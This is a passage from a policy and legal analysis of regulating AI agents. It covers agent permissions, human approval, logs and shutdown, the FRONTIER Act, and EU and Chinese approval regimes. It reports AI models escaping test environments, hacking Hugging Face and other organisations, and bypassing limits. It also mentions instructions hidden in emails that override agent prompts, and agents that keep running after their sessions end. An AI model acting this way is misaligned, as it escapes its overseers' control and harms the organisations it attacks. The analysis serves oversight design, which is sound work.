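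A good statute would probably use all of these. A margin in the model's licence protects best against misuse by strangers, while duties on the bank are better at preventing accidents. The agency could require approval of whole combinations only for Northgate's own products and the most dangerous uses.

### Conditions for running an agent

An agent should have only the permissions its job requires. The bank's agent might be allowed to read invoices and prepare payments but not to change account numbers. The bank's computers have to enforce this limit, because an instruction hidden in an email might override a limit written in Heron's prompt. An inspector can check the limit by logging in with the agent's password and trying something forbidden. The rule is less useful for a coding agent, because permission to run any program gives it most of the powers of the account it uses. A very capable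 model might also bypass the limits on it, as OpenAI's model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

A person should approve actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as large payments and deletions. If every action needed approval, people would soon stop reading the requests, since the agents in Starace's simple loop made an average of 22 tool calls on each of the harder questions. A spending limit should apply to the day's total, because an agent limited to $1,000 per payment could still make 20 payments of $900. The approval screen should show the exact command that the scaffolding is about to run, because Heron's description of it might be wrong.

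The bank should keep records of each tool request, its result, who approved it, and which versions of the model and scaffold were running. The agent must not be able to edit these records. The records would show what the agent did but might not show why. In ARC Prize's tests, the scaffold that worked better carried forward private reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see. After a serious incident, the agency could require Northgate to preserve the reasoning that corresponds to the bank's records.

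An agent may keep acting after its user closes the window, because it may have started other agents or scheduled jobs for the next morning. A working shutdown has to stop calls to the model, cancel the agent's passwords and clear its pending jobs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their own systems, but customers also need a way to shut down the agents they use. A bank could test this by stopping an agent halfway through a practice task and checking whether anything still happens overnight. The bank also needs a safe way to finish interrupted work, since a payroll run that pays half the staff may be worse than one that pays nobody.

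Adding a tool should trigger new tests, because tools that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential files and send email can leak the files. With 10 tools there are 45 pairs to test, which is manageable if the tests are automatic. Testers would need to judge which larger combinations matter.

| Condition | Who can comply under API access | Who can comply after an open-weight release |
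|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Northgate for tools it hosts, the bank for its own systems | The bank |
| Human approval | The bank, though Northgate can require it by contract | The bank |
| Activity records | Northgate for requests and private reasoning, the bank for actions | The bank, which can also record any written reasoning |
| Shutdown | Northgate by closing the account, the bank by cancelling passwords | The bank |
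| Retesting | Northgate for its own tools, the bank for the tools it adds | The bank, with whatever tests Northgate has published |

An honest bank could therefore meet every condition with a downloaded copy of Heron, but Northgate could no longer close the account of a customer who ignored the conditions.

### Approving changes in advance

Requiring a new licence for every added tool would nearly halt product development. An agency could avoid this by approving planned changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices that use AI through what it calls predetermined change control plans.

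FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Northgate's plan might let the company connect its own agent to more calendars, document stores and read-only databases. Each new connection would have to pass tests for hidden instructions and for dangerous combinations with existing tools, and would go to 1% of customers for the first week. If the agent's hacking score rose more than two points above the approved version's, Northgate would have to withdraw the connection and apply for approval. The plan would not cover access to payment systems.

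The comparison is limited because a medical device has a stated purpose, such as finding tumours on a scan. Its maker can therefore say what a successful change looks like, which is much harder to do for a general-purpose agent. The device's maker also controls the changes, whereas the bank can add tools to its agent without telling Northgate. Northgate could publish its approved plan as a template, and the law could exempt customers who followed it from a separate review.

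Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents don't create legally enforceable responsibilities. An AI agency should therefore write the plan into the licence, so that exceeding the plan would breach the licence.

### The other-software clause in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary block a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

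The clause seems to add little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It may be meant to reassure developers that they won't be held responsible for somebody else's faulty software. But the bill's definitions don't cover what counts as a material contribution, which could matter a great deal for agents.

Suppose criminals put Heron in their own attack scaffold and disable a hospital. The scaffold could do nothing without a model, so Heron seems to have contributed. Northgate's lawyers would argue that several other models would have worked as well, and that Heron was fairly harmless until the criminals added their software. They could cite Sonnet 5's score of 13 without a scaffold. If a court accepted that argument, the secretary might have no power over a model that was dangerous only in other people's scaffolds, even though people routinely use models in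 scaffolds.

The argument should probably fail. A model can contribute materially to a harm without being its only cause, and Nadgir and colleagues concluded that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated. The bill also defines deployment to include supplying a model for combination with other software, so its drafters evidently expected such combinations. On this reading, the clause excludes only cases where the model's contribution was trivial, such as Heron correcting the spelling in a ransom note. Congress could settle this by adding that a model's contribution counts even if the harm also required other software.

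The bill requires little of people who build agents on someone else's model. Its reporting duty falls on companies that train frontier models, which must publish a report by the time they deploy a model with a new feature significant enough to need a fresh risk assessment. Northgate might have to report if it gave Heron a tool for running programs, but a bank that added the same tool would not.

### Publishing a scaffold and running an agent

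Scaffold code has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than weights do, because people write it, read it and share it to explain their methods. A rule requiring a permit to post 100 lines of Python would closely resemble the rule in *Junger*, and a court would probably strike it down. A ready-made attack scaffold is easier to restrict, especially under the Third Circuit's approach, which considers what the code is for and how people use it. Even then, a law against knowingly supplying one to criminals would be much safer legally than requiring everyone to get a permit.

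Running an agent is mostly conduct. When the bank's agent moves money, the scaffold sends a command to a machine, and under *Corley* such commands aren't speech. Requirements to limit an agent's permissions, record its actions and test its shutdown should therefore survive a First Amendment challenge. A requirement that a human approve payments and deletions should survive too, but requiring someone to approve every article an agent publishes would burden the user's own speech.

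If Congress gave the agency power over deployment, the agency could put these conditions in Northgate's licence and require Northgate to include some of them in its customer contracts. The bank holds no licence, so the agency would need separate authority to inspect it. A court would probably not infer that authority from a statute about frontier developers, because the authority could extend to almost every business that uses AI. Congress could name the dangerous uses it wants covered, or leave banks and hospitals to their existing regulators.

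The agency would have the least power over a third party who publishes a scaffold but never runs it. It could, however, test Heron in that scaffold and reopen Northgate's licence if the results were bad enough.

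## Approval powers in the European Union and China

Officials in the European Union can step in after a developer releases a model, whereas a company in China must pass an official review before it opens a chatbot to the public. Neither system has to satisfy the First Amendment, so each gives officials some powers that an American agency would struggle to defend.

### What the EU requires before release

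The EU's 2024 AI Act does not require a licence for a general-purpose model. Northgate could sell Heron in Paris without EU approval.

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Northgate would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it would reach it. It would also have to look for and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents, and protect both the weights and the servers that hold them. Recital 114, an explanatory passage of the Act, calls for testing, particularly before the model first goes on the market, but lets the developer do it. The Act therefore includes most of the steps of an application procedure, but no regulator decides whether the model may be released.

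Northgate would have to keep two sets of documents. The first, listed in Annex XI, is for regulators who ask for it. It covers Heron's architecture, how Northgate trained it, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the training was meant to optimise, where the data came from and how Northgate filtered it, and how much computation the training used. For a model with systemic risk, Northgate would also have to describe its test methods and results, any fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

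The second set is for businesses that build on the model. Under *Annex XII*, the bank would learn Heron's architecture and number of parameters, how it can interact with outside software, what tools it needs, and how much text it can take in. The annex doesn't list safety test results. The Act has a general requirement that these businesses be able to understand a model's capabilities and limits, but the bank might still build an agent without learning how vulnerable Heron is to instructions hidden in an email.

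### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The EU published it on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined to sign that summer.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept. By the time it releases a model, it must normally give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report is close to a safety case, but nobody has to approve it.

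Developers must protect their weights against insiders and outside criminals, which is roughly SL3 on the scale described earlier. They must also bring in independent testers, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. They have five days to report a theft of the weights and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

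A company that breaks the code hasn't necessarily broken the law, because it can show compliance in other ways. But the Commission has to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

### From a request to a recall

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the steps.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by asking the developer for its documents and any other information needed to judge compliance. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

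If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. Article 92 lets the Commission ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That is probably enough to inspect Heron's training code, though the article doesn't mention weights.

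Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell Northgate to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission does so, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If Northgate promises to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June 2026 had no comparable legal force.

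The article lets the Commission demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It doesn't repeat that condition for a recall, even though a recall is more drastic, and requires only that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect good evidence, but the wording might let the Commission move faster in an emergency than the full sequence suggests.

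The Act calls all of these measures "requests", but under *Article 101* a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Northgate had a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. That should persuade most companies to comply, although one that expected to earn far more from a model might be tempted to pay the fine. A recall would have little effect once Heron's weights were public, even if Northgate obeyed it.

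### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers came quickly, in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public.

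In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests to developers of the most advanced models. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that about ten developers received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The recipients included Chinese companies. The safety questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models can't escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

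On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This seriously weakens any system that relies on self-reporting, because companies can't report escapes they haven't noticed.

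The Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. They also want it to build the capacity to check what developers declare, such as their use of computation.

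Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission said publicly that it had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

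### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

The companies have a strong defence. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) of the Act exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had entered service because it escaped from a test.

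An anonymous Commission official answered that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays both comments, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison explains why officials want this power, but it doesn't identify a provision of the Act that grants it. OpenAI hadn't offered anyone the model that broke into Hugging Face. The Act's research exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which excludes an accidental escape.

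The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to address dangers that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources seem to make a similar argument, since they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, once a developer puts a model on the market, the Commission can ask how the developer controlled the risks of building it.

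But that argument doesn't cover a model the company never releases. If the exemption holds, Northgate could keep Heron for its own research, and the Commission would have very little authority over it, even if the tests went badly.

### China's review before launch

China's "filing" procedure works much more like a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists a licensing regime among the burdens the country's AI companies already face.

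China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes almost any public chatbot. The Measures don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It submits its own security assessment, its terms of service, the rules its staff use to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials review the file and test the model, and the national CAC makes the final decision. An app that merely calls a model already on file needs only a simpler local registration.

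In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document that sets the pass marks. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

| What the company checks | Pass mark in the 2024 document |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 random items of training data, read by people | At least 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
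| Questions it should refuse | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last two rows limit both kinds of error, as a good classifier rule should, but here the limits mostly serve censorship. The document lists 31 risks for companies to test for, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, followed by discrimination, commercial abuses and privacy. It covers weapons and malicious software only briefly, as longer-term concerns, so a model could pass the review and still be very good at hacking.

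A company could also pass the data test after training its model on a great deal of forbidden material, since the allowed 4% of a billion documents is 40 million. The blocked keywords and the refusal tests probably do more to control what users see.

Under the 2024 document, companies that build on another developer's model must also use one that is already on file. A Chinese start-up therefore couldn't offer the public a service built on Heron unless Northgate had gone through the filing procedure.

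Officials can approve services quickly. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect. Others waited much longer. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in July 2024 that the company had failed at first for unclear reasons, asked its peers what to change, and needed months to pass. The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024. It publishes the names of services that succeed but not of those it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it refuses.

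### The draft export controls of October 2026

The filing rules control what people in China can use. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. Companies would need a licence to export 26 of the 40 and could not export the other 14. Those 14 include the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or central government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*.

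For other advanced models, the licence requirement would cover the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture, and techniques for training and for faster inference. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it met any one of three tests:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October, and the largest stood at about a fifth of it.
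- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, how much people use it, safety, training efficiency or other measures.

The second test suits conditions in China, where developers are short of chips and often build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each task. Such models look weaker than they are when measured by computation. But a developer could avoid the test by keeping its model just below two trillion parameters. The third test gives officials a lot of discretion, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and rankings often disagree. Read literally, it would require a licence even for a weak model if it ranked among the world's ten safest.

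*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the ministries would leave access through APIs, websites and apps outside the controls. If a customer in Toronto sent Kimi a question, that would not count as an export. Commerce took the opposite position on Fable in June. Under the Chinese proposal, putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, although The Straits Times reports that a company using its own foreign servers could qualify for an automatic licence.

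The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, and companies could export technology for open-source development once they had registered the export, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. It is less clear how the exemption would apply to new weights, which aren't public until the developer uploads them. Automatic licensing suggests that the developer would have to register but could expect approval. That would keep Chinese open-weight models available for now, while giving officials a list of planned releases and a procedure they could tighten later. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final.

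The public could comment until 15 November, but one requirement took effect at once. Companies must register exports of all 40 technologies in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list.

### The four parts, and what limits the regulators

| Part | EU AI Act | China's filing | China's draft export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
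| Training algorithm | Documents on method, data and computation; source code on request | Checks on training data and labelling | Licence to send code and training techniques abroad |
| Weights | Protection against theft; possible recall of the model | Tests of what the model writes | Licence to send covered weights abroad, automatic in some open-source cases |
| Inference and safeguards | Developer must test and reduce serious risks | Keyword lists and refusal tests | Licence for techniques that speed up inference; API access exempt |
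| Scaffolding | Information for businesses that build on the model | Local registration for apps that use a filed model | Ban on exporting agents for the most sensitive uses |

The EU's rules cover training algorithms, weights, inference and scaffolding, but mostly through documents and the developer's own tests. China's filing procedure is strongest on outputs and covers training algorithms the least.

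The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and either right could support a challenge. European courts would mainly ask whether the measure is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim, is suited to that aim, and goes no further than necessary. They would not begin, as American courts do, by asking whether weights are speech. If the Commission recalled Heron over a hacking risk, it would have to explain why a better classifier or a limit on customers would not have been enough. This test is more flexible than strict scrutiny, and the Commission could probably defend a narrow ban on weapons instructions without much trouble.

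Northgate would have procedural rights too. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that developers get the protections of an existing EU regulation on product safety checks, including reasons for a measure and normally at least ten working days to respond before it takes effect. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must disclose its preliminary findings and hear the company. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Northgate could also ask them to annul a recall, but the recall would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it.

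Trade secret protection limits how officials may use evidence more than what evidence they may demand. The Commission can ask for source code, but Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who handles it to keep it confidential. The 60 outside experts on the scientific panel have each signed a confidentiality declaration, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Northgate could therefore object to a careless procedure, but probably couldn't refuse an inspection just because its algorithms were valuable.

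Courts limit Chinese regulators much less. Article 35 of China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts don't strike down laws or regulations for violating it. The Administrative Litigation Law lets a company sue an agency over an individual decision. But the courts answer to the Communist Party, and a developer that will need the CAC's approval for its next service has little reason to sue over the current one.
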